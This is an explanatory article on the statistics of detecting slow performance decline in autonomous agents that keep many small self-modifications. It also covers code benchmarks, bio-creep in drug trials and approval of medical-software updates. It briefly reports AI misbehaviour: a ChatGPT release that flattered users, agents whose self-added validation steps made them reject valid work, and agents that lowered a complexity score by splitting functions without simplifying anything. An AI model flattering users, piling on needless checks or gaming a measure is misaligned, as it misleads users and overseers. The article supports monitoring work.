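# Detecting slow degradation from many small changes made by an autonomous agent

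## Why small harmful changes pass ordinary tests

An autonomous agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, choosing its own actions and calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, with little human supervision. Some agents also modify themselves by rewriting their instructions, adding to their memory or repairing their tools. Others maintain and modify a codebase. Slow degradation occurs when every such change passes its test but the system as a whole gets worse. Detecting it is mostly a statistical problem, and much of the theory comes from factory quality control and drug trials, where people had the same problem long before language models existed.

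### What an agent changes

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a scaffold, which consists of prompts (standing instructions), memory, tools, and the control logic that determines what happens next. An agent can change any part of the scaffold, and in some systems it also produces the data used to retrain the model's weights. Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to undo than weight changes. Only durable changes of either kind matter here, because notes that the agent throws away at the end of a task cannot accumulate.

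*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) divides self-improvement among a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that suggests a modification, and a gate that adopts or rejects it using an acceptance test. A modification that passes becomes a kept change, and the current version is the system with all the changes kept so far. The simplest gate, a greedy one, adopts any modification that scores higher than the current version on a fixed set of validation tasks.

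Such loops can run fast. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edited the training code of a small language model (not its own code) to improve a single metric. The agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Ordinary product development is not much slower. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that five open-source scaffolds for coding agents had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, with a median review time under four hours for a proposed code change.

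### One loss of a tenth of a point

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks and keeps one change a day, and each change lowers its success rate by 0.1 percentage points on average. Its success rate falls to 85% after 50 days and 80% after 100. The operator evaluates the agent on 1,000 tasks a day and would not knowingly accept that decline, but no single day's test stops it.

A success rate measured on 1,000 tasks is only an estimate of the true rate. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is √(p(1−p)/n) for a true rate p and n independent tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for language-model evaluations. In this example, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points. A comparison of two versions includes the sampling error of both measurements, which raises the standard error by a factor of √2, to about 1.34 points. One change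 lowers the success rate by about 0.1 points, a thirteenth of that standard error.

The usual test for a real difference starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the analyst rejects only on strong evidence. Here, it is that today's version succeeds exactly as often as yesterday's. The analyst divides the measured difference by its standard error to get a z-score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that if the null hypothesis is true, there is a 32% chance of a z-score beyond 1 in either direction and a 5% chance of one beyond 1.96. Rejecting the null hypothesis beyond 1.96 is therefore a test at the two-sided 5% level.

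The test can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a rejection when nothing has changed, and a missed detection is a failure to reject when the loss is real. Power is the probability of detecting a real loss of a given size; 80% is a common target. False alarms multiply with the number of tests. Had all 700 of Karpathy's experiments been worthless, a test at this level would still have marked some 17 of them as significant improvements. (Chance was probably not the main story there, since the 20 tweaks also cut the training time of a larger model, a speed-up of 11%.)

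The test has almost no power to detect a single change in the running example. It finds a significant drop about 3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a change that does nothing, and it finds a significant improvement about 2% of the time. An operator who blocks only significantly worse changes will therefore let this one through about 97% of the time. A greedy gate is stricter, but at this effect size it still adopts the harmful change a little under half the time. Under this gate, an agent that proposes two such changes a day keeps about one of them.

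### How many runs a real test needs

Let δ be the loss to detect and n the number of runs per arm, meaning on each of the two versions. The standard error of the difference is √(2p(1−p)/n). Rejection requires a measured difference of 1.96 standard errors. Measured differences scatter around the true loss, so to clear that threshold 80% of the time the true loss has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, 2.80 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

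n ≈ 15.7 × p(1−p) / δ²

because 2 × 2.80² is about 15.7. The square in the denominator causes all the trouble. A standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many runs, and detecting one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

At 90% success, p(1−p) is 0.09, so detecting a single loss of 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.4 million runs per arm. At 1,000 runs a day, each arm would take almost four years, but the agent replaces the version the next day. Detecting the combined 5-point loss from fifty such changes takes about 565 runs per arm. The short formula slightly underestimates the runs needed for large losses, because it uses the variance at 90% success for both versions, and results vary more at 85%. The formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses each version's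 own variance and gives about 680 runs per arm.

| Kept changes | Total loss (points) | Runs per arm, short formula | Runs per arm, separate variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,410,000 | 1,420,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 14,100 | 14,700 |
| 20 | 2 | 3,500 | 3,800 |
| 50 | 5 | 565 | 680 |
| 100 | 10 | 140 | 200 |

An operator can detect the total loss from many changes even when the loss from each one is too small to detect. The total loss grows in proportion to the number of kept changes, while the number of runs needed to detect it falls roughly with the square of that number. With 1,000 runs of each version, a comparison between the original and the current version has 80% power to detect a loss of about 4 points, which the agent in the example accumulates in six weeks. This only works if the operator still has the original version. An operator who compares each version with the one before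 it has to detect a 0.1-point difference every time, a problem known from drug trials as bio-creep.

Running both versions on the same tasks and analysing the difference task by task helps, but not enough. It removes the noise caused by some tasks being harder than others. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that such paired tests needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions. The running example would then still need about 650,000 tasks per change. In the best case, the agent has no randomness and the change breaks one task in a thousand without affecting any other result. Agents built on language models rarely meet these conditions, and even then Kotawala's formula gives about 7,800 tasks, which would take eight days to run for one day's change.

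Other corrections increase the number of runs required. The standard-error formula assumes that tasks are independent, but many evaluations contain groups of related questions. Miller found that accounting for these groups could triple the standard error, which would require nine times as many runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If an operator's own pipeline has this error, it needs roughly three to six times as many runs as calculated.

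Existing benchmarks were not designed to detect effects this small. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he therefore suggests at least 1,000 for a new evaluation. Detecting a 0.1-point loss would take 900 times as many. Benchmarks are often too small even for comparing different models. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, could not detect four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten with the standard 80% power at the 5% level. Card and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem in standard language-processing test sets, which motivated *evalci* (2026), a software library for this kind of calculation.

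### What software tests catch

Much software testing involves no sampling. A regression test runs code and checks that its output hasn't changed, which works well for behaviour that breaks every time. Coding agents cause many failures of this kind. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 requests on the same code. For every model, the most common kind of first failure (37 to 55% of them) was a regression, in which the agent did what the request asked but broke something else. A protected test of existing behaviour failed in 1,251 of these 1,329 regressions. Language models assigned the failure labels, so the percentages are a rough guide, but a good test suite would clearly catch many of these regressions.

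An ordinary test would not catch a new prompt that lowers the success rate from 90% to 89.9%, because no particular behaviour breaks every time. Ben Sghaier and colleagues give the best evidence that this happens in practice. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and kept the language model fixed. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly across the releases, while the number of tokens and tool calls used rose, in some cases to more than double. Every example of lost quality they documented had passed all of the project's automated checks.

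Selection explains part of that last result, since a change that failed its checks would probably not have shipped. The sample is also small. If a release fixes about half the bugs, two releases with 50 runs each must differ by about 28 percentage points for an unpaired test to reach 80% power. The study shows that automated checks miss real losses of quality, but it can't establish whether many tiny losses accumulated between releases.

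### Four patterns of decline

An average loss of 0.1 points per change can come from very different histories, and a method that works for one can fail for another.

A sudden drop in performance is easy to detect. Statisticians call the moment it happens a change point. *AgentAssay* (2026) opens with a hypothetical agent that sorts customer-support tickets with 93% accuracy on Monday and 71% on Wednesday. About 44 tickets per arm are enough to detect a fall of that size. The team in the scenario has enough data but doesn't measure the drop, and learns of it from customer complaints.

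In a steady slope like the one in the running example, no single day stands out. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an agent that stored its problem-solving skills in a collection of limited size. As the agent moved from algebra to geometry and then to number theory, new skills pushed out the least-used old ones, and its algebra score kept falling. The score ended at 82.6%, against 84.4% for a copy that protected its older skills. The gap was under two points after the whole sequence, so each update may have lowered the score only slightly. Methods for detecting this pattern have to accumulate evidence over time, as the CUSUM detector does.

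Many good changes may also mask a few bad ones. Suppose nine changes in ten gain 0.1 points and the tenth loses 1.9. The average is the same −0.1, but the harm is much easier to detect, because finding a loss of 1.9 points takes about 4,200 runs per arm rather than 1.4 million. If the good changes gain slightly more, the total can rise while the bad ones remain. Gao and colleagues ran a greedy gate for 30 rounds on three benchmarks with two models, using 200 validation tasks for each benchmark. On average, 45.59% of the updates it accepted were not improvements. The agents still ended 8 to 36 points above where they started, but on average they lost about 5 points from an earlier high during the run. The set-up suggests that the 45.59% is based on the 300 held-out test tasks for each benchmark. If so, the figure is noisy, because small gains and small losses are hard to tell apart with so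 few tasks. The 5-point loss is harder to attribute to noise, and it fell to 0.05 points under the stricter gate that Gao and colleagues propose.

Finally, some changes do harm only in combination. In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, an agent revised its own workflow after failures on complex customer-service tasks, often by adding a validation step. Each addition was reasonable, since a check can stop a malformed intermediate result from ruining a long task. Together, the checks caused the workflow to reject valid actions and abandon episodes it could have saved. On simple tasks, the final workflow succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a branch that started from the same workflow but had to stay close to its original behaviour.

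Their mathematical analysis suggests why early tests would miss this. If a system is already well tuned for its old tasks, the damage from a small update in a harmful direction grows with the square of the update's size, so k equal updates in the same direction do k² times the damage of one. If the first lowers the score by 0.002 points, fifty lower it by 5 points, yet even the fiftieth adds only about 0.2. The argument assumes a smooth loss function, which fits model weights better than prompts or workflows, so for prompts and workflows it is more of an analogy than a proof. Codebases seem to show a similar acceleration. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which had agents develop the same software through a series of milestones, attributes the agents' performance ceiling to unrepaired regressions, which meant that each milestone started from worse code than the last.

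An acceptance test offers some protection against harmful combinations of changes. It compares the proposed change with the current version, which already contains every change kept earlier, so if two changes clash badly, the test of the second will probably reveal it. The harm is then attributed to the second change, perhaps wrongly. This protection disappears when an agent tests several changes in parallel against the same older version and keeps them all.

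### Decline from outside

A score can fall for reasons other than the agent's changes. In the ticket-sorting scenario, the team had refined its prompt on Monday, but the score dropped because the provider had updated the language model without announcing it. Users may also start to bring harder tasks, or a website that the agent depends on may change its layout. Conversely, Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that developers regularly and mistakenly blame the language model for quality losses that follow a scaffold update.

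To separate the effect of the agent's changes from that of the environment, an operator can run a fixed earlier version, called the reference version, next to the current one on the same tasks, on the same day and with the same underlying model. Suppose that on day 50 the agent of the running example scores 80% instead of the expected 85%. If the reference version has fallen from 90% to 85%, the environment accounts for 5 points of the drop and the kept changes for the other 5. If the reference version still scores 90%, the changes account for all 10. Telling 85% from 80% takes about 900 runs of each version, so the operator can do it in a day, but running both versions doubles the amount of evaluation.

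A loss cannot always be attributed to the agent's change or the environment alone. A prompt that the agent tuned to the quirks of one model may lose more performance after a model update than the older prompt does, in which case both the change and the update contribute to the loss. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a shift in the tasks led the agent to rewrite itself, and the rewriting then damaged its older skills. Longer comparisons are also easy to invalidate. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a limit on the total loss across a series of reference versions, but the sum is valid only while the metric and the distribution of tasks stay the same.

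### The order of the work

Measurement comes first because errors in it affect every later step. Lonkar points out that a change can alter the mechanism that produces the evidence, for example the format of the output that an evaluator scores. The operator then chooses a reference version and stores it in a form that will still run months later. With both in place, an acceptance test for each change can stop large losses, which in the running example are those of about 4 points or more. The operator has to find the rest by monitoring the accumulated total. The monitor needs an alarm threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but later detection, and each further day of waiting loses another 0.1 points. After an alarm, the operator has to work out which of perhaps fifty kept changes did the damage, a step called attribution. Only then can the operator choose sensibly between removing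 the harmful changes and a rollback, which restores an earlier version whole and so discards the good changes too.

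## Choosing what to measure

The success rate in the running example is an outcome measure, because it records whether the agent did its job. A leading measure records something that should get worse before outcomes do, such as how much work the next change to a codebase takes. A good leading measure can let an operator detect degradation weeks earlier.

A measure reveals a decline earlier if each kept change moves it further relative to how much it varies from task to task. Suppose a change lowers an agent's success rate by 0.1 percentage points from 90%. At that rate, the result of a single task has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the change moves success by one three-hundredth of a standard deviation. If the same change also raises token use by 0.5%, and token use has a standard deviation of half its average, then it moves token use by one hundredth of a standard deviation, three times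 as far. With 1,000 runs each of the original and the current version, an operator has 80% power to detect a 6.3% rise in token use, which builds up in 13 days. A detectable drop in success takes about six weeks to build up.

An agent may use more tokens because it has started to check its work, so an early signal is useful only if failures tend to follow it. Most research on this question is about code.

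### Code that agents extend themselves

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an agent has to build on its own earlier decisions. The agent writes a program from a specification and then extends it, over three to eight checkpoints in total. It starts each checkpoint with no memory of the last, so only the code carries over. The specifications describe the program's visible behaviour and leave the internal structure to the agent. Hidden tests check the old requirements along with the new ones. One problem begins with text search in Python files and later adds other languages, so an agent that hard-codes Python at the start has to rewrite a lot.

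The benchmark has two measures of code quality, both of which ignore whether the code works. Structural erosion is the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complex. Its basis is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. Each function has a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Take a program with ten functions of complexity 4 and 16 lines each, and one of complexity 20 and 100 lines. The small functions have a mass of 16 each and the large one has 200, so erosion is 200/360, or 56%. Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines.

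The first version of *SlopCodeBench* appeared in March 2026 and the revised version in May. Their numbers differ enough that it matters which version is quoted. Here, a run is one agent's attempt at one problem, across all of the problem's checkpoints.

| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 20 | 36 |
| Checkpoints | 93 | 196 |
| Models | 11 | 15 |
| Runs in which erosion rose | 80% | 77% |
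| Runs in which verbosity rose | 89.8% | 75.5% |
| Most checkpoints solved by any model | 17.2% | 14.8% |
| Human-written projects for comparison | 48 | 473 |

In one run from the May version, the main function written by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human-written projects, so a rise alone is not unusual. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion rose five times faster per step in the agents' code. That ratio is not very reliable, because an agent's step adds a set of new features to a small program, while a human step covers the changes between two randomly sampled commits (saved changes) in a project that is often much larger.

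Asking for better code reduced the level of erosion more than it slowed its growth. With a prompt to avoid common kinds of bad code, average erosion in GPT 5.5's code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but quality still declined from checkpoint to checkpoint, and the share of checkpoints solved fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

The May version tested models up to GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7. By November 2026, the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a company that supports the project, had results for newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the most checkpoints, 32 of 196, compared with 29 for GPT 5.5. Its code was half as verbose (0.16 against 0.32) but slightly more eroded (0.56 against 0.49). Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had an erosion of 0.47, and Opus 5.5 had 0.50 or 0.70 depending on the reasoning effort setting. Newer models have not clearly solved the erosion problem. The leaderboard gives only average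 levels, so it can't be used to update the 77% and 75.5% in the table, which apply to the models of spring 2026.

### Longer histories

Eight checkpoints are few compared with the hundred changes in the running example. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 stretches of history from 68 real Python projects, averaging 233 days and 71 commits each. Agents start from the code at the beginning of a stretch and have up to 20 rounds to reproduce the behaviour of the code at the end. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent implements them.

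The code gets a score a after each round. It is 0 if the code passes as many tests as it did at the start, 1 if it passes as many as the developers' final version, and −1 if it fails everything. The overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over N rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ, for i = 1 to N

A γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 over four rounds, and another scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Both have an unweighted average of 0.45. With γ = 1.5, the first agent's weighted average is still 0.45, but the second's is 0.53 because it improved each round.

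EvoScore can miss decline because it measures the net change in passing tests. An agent that fixes ten tests and breaks ten others scores 0, the same as one that did nothing. *SWE-Milestone* avoids this by scoring new functions and preserved behaviour separately. Chen and colleagues add a second measure, the zero-regression rate, which is the share of histories in which the agent never broke a test that had passed before. They tested 18 models from eight providers, all from early 2026 or before. Most had a zero-regression rate below 0.25, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, exceeded 0.5. An agent can have a low rate over whole histories even if it is fairly careful with each change. If all 20 rounds carry the same independent risk, a rate of 0.25 means that about 7% of rounds break something.

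*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent up to 100 successive change requests for one type of program, a web server that stores and returns data. Each request bundles five changes, such as a new field or a renamed one. Software generates the tests, and the run ends when the agent fails them. Sobal and colleagues ran seven open-weight models in six scaffolds on the same 20 scenarios. Without feedback from the tests, the best combination (GLM-5 in a simple scaffold) lasted 6.2 turns on average, counting the initial program as the first. In another scaffold, GLM-5 lasted 57 turns when it got detailed error messages and two retries per turn, but only 10.7 when it was told just that some test had failed. Closed models were left out because of the cost, estimated at about $22,700 for GPT-5.5 in one scaffold, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

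Run length seems sensitive to small changes in reliability, but it is also noisy. If the agent passes each request with a fixed probability and runs have no upper limit, a drop from 99% to 98% halves the average run, from about 99 requests to 49. Under the same assumptions, the standard deviation of run length is about as large as the average. With 20 scenarios, a gap of 17 turns between two ways of generating requests for GLM-5 was not statistically significant.

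### Which measures predict later failure

Both of these benchmarks measure outcomes over long sequences and show that failures accumulate, but an operator would also like to know whether a measure like erosion gives warning of them. The evidence so far is mostly negative. In the May version of SlopCodeBench, erosion at one checkpoint had practically zero correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018) and a weak correlation with its cost (0.167). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. Those correlations may also be misleading, because later checkpoints have more code and may have harder requirements.

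Separating those two explanations requires running the same task from two starting points. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 chains of three maintenance tasks from 50 real projects. They gave each later task to an agent twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's. Five coding systems with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) produced 1,996 pairs. The agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when the tests of earlier tasks also had to pass.

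Nearly all of that gap came from tests that were already failing. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code failed an earlier test before the new task began, and only 1.9% of these cases ended with every test passing. The success rate on the new task was also 7.6 points lower than when the agent started from the developers' code. Where the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, it was no worse as a starting point (+2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues found that none of six properties of the earlier changes, including size and complexity, predicted when the agent's code would hinder the new task. They had only 36 such cases, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

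*SlopCodeBench* reports correlations and Pan and colleagues report a comparison, but *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested an intervention. After every change, software gave the agent a list of the functions it had just made too complex. The study covered four models from the second half of 2026. On SlopCodeBench problems, GPT-6 Luna's erosion fell from 0.70 to almost zero, and the other three models also lost nearly all of theirs. The agents did not pass more hidden tests, although they should have if erosion caused failures within a few checkpoints. With feedback on both complexity and test coverage, the pooled estimate was a loss of 1.7 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.1.

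It is too early to dismiss erosion as a measure, for two reasons. First, the sequences were short, and Chapados and colleagues expect the benefit of simple code to appear in larger codebases. Second, an agent can lower its erosion score without simplifying anything. If it splits the function of complexity 20 in the earlier example into five functions of complexity 5 or less, erosion drops from 56% to zero even though every branch remains. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, only 8 to 18% of the improvement on SlopCodeBench remained for three of the models. Total branching did fall by 14 to 21%, so some of the simplification was real. A leading measure will therefore probably become less informative if an operator asks the agent to reduce it.

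Smaller studies had similar results. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compared how well an agent could build on code by agents and by humans, and standard measures of structure generally did not explain the differences. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which used six pairs of cleaner and messier codebases, cleaner code did not change whether agents finished their tasks, but they reopened files they had already edited about a third less often. Effort might therefore change before outcomes do. The rising token use in Ben Sghaier and colleagues' study of Qwen Code is also slight evidence of this. However, Pan and colleagues found that when agents solved the task from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code, a difference that could easily be chance.

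The best-supported warning sign for a codebase is the number of earlier tests that the current version fails. The tests have to include some that the agent never sees, as they did in Pan and colleagues' experiment. Erosion and token use are easy to record and may justify a closer look, but nobody has shown that they predict failure well enough to trigger an alarm. An operator can also directly measure how much harder the codebase has become to change by giving the same agent the same change requests on an old copy and on the current one.

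### Pairing and repeated runs

Whatever the measure, comparing two versions on the same tasks makes it less noisy. Suppose an operator runs an older and a newer version on the same 1,000 tasks, and their results differ on 6% of them. The 940 tasks on which they agree cancel out of the comparison, so all the uncertainty comes from the other 60. When the difference between the versions is small, its standard error is approximately

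√60 / 1,000 = 0.77 percentage points

For two independent samples of 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference was 1.34 points. Pairing the results by task reduces it by a factor of 1.73, as much as tripling the number of tasks would. This is because two unrelated sets of results at 90% success would disagree on 18% of tasks, while these versions disagree on 6%.

Suppose 35 of the 60 tasks went from success to failure and 25 went from failure to success. The measured loss is 1.0 point, or 1.3 standard errors. McNemar's test, which Pan and colleagues used, treats the 60 tasks as tosses of a fair coin. Sixty tosses give a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a decline. With 80% power, the paired comparison detects a loss of about 2.2 points, which the agent in the running example reaches after just over three weeks instead of six.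 This advantage probably shrinks as changes accumulate, because versions that have drifted further apart will get different results on more tasks.

Some of the disagreement is unrelated to the changes, because an agent built on a language model can fail a task today that it solved yesterday. Running each task several times reduces this noise. If this noise caused all of the 6% disagreement, running each version four times per task would halve the standard error to 0.39 points. Using four times as many tasks would reduce it at least as much, so repeated runs make most sense when tasks are scarce. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* has only 34 tasks, each allowing up to 20 hours of work, and runs every model on each task five times.

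Comparing a version with itself is a useful check for noise. Pan and colleagues' experiment included this control because both arms started the first task from identical code. The arms still differed by 1.8 points. This suggests that the 2.7-point advantage of clean agent-written code is also noise, but it doesn't weaken the main finding of a 14-point loss.

Pairing does not correct for similarities between tasks. In another benchmark, with 35 software updates from six projects, Chapados and colleagues found significant effects on erosion in seven of eight comparisons when they treated the updates as independent, but in only four when they accounted for similarities within projects.

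### Frozen and refreshed tasks

A frozen task set lets an operator compare scores from different months, provided that the scoring and test conditions stay frozen too. SWE-bench warns that results from releases 1.x and 2.x of its evaluation agent may not be comparable, because the newer release passes commands to tools differently. Scoring rules can change with less notice. In October 2026, Snorkel AI listed the GPT 5.5 run on SlopCodeBench with a verbosity of 0.27 and 25% of lines matching patterns of wasteful code. In November, it listed the same run with 0.32 and 89%. Under the published definitions, verbosity includes every line that matches a pattern, so it cannot be 0.32 when 89% of lines match. An operator who stores the agent's raw outputs can at least rescore old versions when a rule changes.

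Frozen tasks also become outdated as users bring new kinds of work, and an agent whose acceptance tests reuse the same tasks can become good at only those tasks. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, rightly holds that showing an agent has improved requires a benefit on matched tasks it has not used before. The operator therefore needs a second set of tasks, refreshed regularly from recent work.

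Scores from different batches of refreshed tasks are not directly comparable. For example, Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 at 64.8% on version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with regularly updated tasks, and at 65.8% on version 4.1. That one-point shift equals ten days of decline in the running example. Running both the old and the current version of the system on each new batch, and recording only the difference between their scores, solves this problem. If the current version matches the old one on the frozen tasks but scores lower on the fresh ones, it has probably adapted to the frozen set.

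### Subgroups

Averages can hide a large loss in one type of task. Suppose the tasks in the running example fall into ten equally common types, and only one of them gets worse. After ten days, success on that type has fallen from 90% to 80%, but overall success has fallen only from 90% to 89%. Detecting the overall loss takes about 14,700 runs per arm, or 15 days of evaluation, while detecting the loss within that type takes about 200 runs per arm, or two days at 100 tasks of that type a day.

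SlopCodeBench reports a real case of this. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the pass rate fell 5 points on broad functionality tests (from 62.7% to 57.7%) and 18 points on error-handling tests (from 80.1% to 62.2%). A subgroup can also be a quality, such as flattery, rather than a type of task. In 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Its overall measures had looked good because no measure that could block the release covered flattery.

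Dividing tasks into more subgroups produces more false alarms. An operator who tests 20 subgroups daily at the 5% level will get about one a day. Meta measures small pieces of code separately to find tiny slowdowns in its software, and it needs heavy filtering to remove the false alarms. For most operators, a few subgroups chosen in advance, each with enough tasks to detect a loss that matters, will be more useful than a long list.

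## Comparing with a fixed reference version

An operator who compares each version only with the one before it can keep every single loss small and still put no limit on the total. The usual tool for such a comparison is a non-inferiority test. Its null hypothesis is that the change lowers the success rate by at least a set amount, the non-inferiority margin ε, and the operator keeps the change only if the data reject that hypothesis. Each kept change may then cost almost ε, so the total loss after k kept changes can reach

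k × ε

More data would not help. Even with perfect measurements, a series of changes that each lose slightly less than ε would pass every test.

In the running example, 1,000 runs of each version give the measured difference a standard error of 1.34 percentage points. To pass, a change needs a measured loss at least 1.96 standard errors (2.6 points) smaller than the margin, so with a margin of 4 points the measured loss must be below 1.4 points. A harmless change passes about 85% of the time, and a change that lowers the score by 0.1 points passes about 83% of the time. After 23 kept changes, the permitted loss is 92 points in total, which is more than the agent's starting score. A margin of 0.1 points would still permit a loss of 10 points over 100 changes, and each test would take about 1.4 million runs of each version.

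Adding up the measured differences doesn't give the total change reliably either. If each test uses fresh runs, the errors accumulate, and after 50 changes the sum has a standard error of about 9.5 points. Selection also biases the sum upward. Under a greedy gate, the kept changes in the example would show an average measured gain of about 1 point each, although each one actually lowers performance by 0.1 points. After five of them, the operator's log would show a gain of 5 points, although the agent would be half a point worse.

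Suppose instead that the operator stores the original version as a reference and compares every proposed version with it, allowing a total loss of 5 points. The test uses the same number of runs but now counts losses from earlier changes. A proposal passes if its measured loss from the reference is below 2.4 points, so half of the agent's proposals fail after about 24 kept changes. At a true loss of 5 points, one proposal in 40 passes, and at 6 points, about one in 300 does. The true loss can still slightly exceed the limit because a long series of tests will include some lucky results, so the tests also need a shared error budget.

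### Bio-creep in drug trials

Bio-creep is the decline that can build up over successive drug trials when each new drug is compared with the one before it. When an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with an existing one. A slightly weaker drug may be worth having if it is safer or cheaper, so the trial only has to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a margin. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, describe how a slightly inferior drug can become the comparator for the next trial, and so on until the comparators are no better than a placebo. They consider this easy to prevent by always choosing the best available comparator. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), which discusses migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original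 placebo-controlled trials, which would serve as a fixed reference.

Fleming (2008) warns in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* that ineffective drugs could reach the market after two or three generations of trials with a generous margin. In a trial of 300 patients with a cure rate of 80% and a margin of 15 percentage points, a new antibiotic can pass with a measured cure rate 5.9 points lower than the old one's. A drug that is truly 10 points worse passes 18% of the time.

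One of Fleming's examples is a series of antifungal drugs. The evidence for the first came from trials with fewer than 100 patients. The second matched the first, with both succeeding in 49% of patients. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second, and an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the evidence inadequate. With a margin of 15 points, voriconazole could have passed and become a weaker comparator for a fourth drug. The second drug's success rate was 49% in one trial and 30.1% in the other largely because the trials defined persistent fever differently. Success rates from different trials in such a series may therefore not be comparable, even for the same drug.

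It is less clear how often bio-creep happens. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 trials, the first of which compared a drug with a placebo. Each later drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's benefit, and it became the next comparator only if its estimated benefit was higher. When each drug's effect stayed constant, at most 6% of the series in any setting led to the approval of an ineffective drug. When the share of patients who could respond to these drugs fell from 95% to 45% over the series, the maximum rose to 16%.

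These fairly low rates may not apply to agents. In most of the simulations, a new drug's quality did not depend on the current comparator, whereas an agent's proposal modifies the current version, so it inherits that version's losses. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also simulated new drugs that were on average slightly worse than the current comparator. In one setting where the share of responsive patients shrank, this raised the proportion of series that approved an ineffective drug from zero to 23%.

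The margins in real trials also offer limited protection. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) collected 174 trials and found a median margin of 10 points for outcomes such as cured or not cured. In a simulation where 69% of the tested treatments were worse than the standard, on average 52% of those that passed were still worse. The 69% is an assumption, but the result shows that the value of a test with a wide margin depends heavily on the quality of the proposals.

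### Approval policies for medical software

The same problem arises with medical software, and the case is much closer to that of a self-modifying agent because manufacturers can update software far more often than drugs. In 2019, the FDA outlined a scheme that would let manufacturers update AI software without a new review each time if they followed a procedure agreed in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies what that procedure should be.

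Their acceptability rule allows for several measures of performance. A new model f′ is an acceptable update to a model f if

m(f′) ≥ m(f) − ε on every measure m, and m(f′) > m(f) on at least one

The margin ε can differ between measures. With only one measure, the rule requires an improvement, so a decline can only come from measurement error. With two measures, the rule allows a change that improves one and worsens the other, and a series of such changes can make both worse.

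For example, a diagnostic model might have a sensitivity of 80% (the share of sick patients it identifies) and a specificity of 80% (the share of healthy patients it clears), with ε set to 5 points. An update that lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25% is acceptable. A second update that then raises sensitivity to 78.75% and lowers specificity to 78.75% is also acceptable. But the resulting model is 1.25 points worse than the original on both measures, and would not be acceptable as a direct update to the original.

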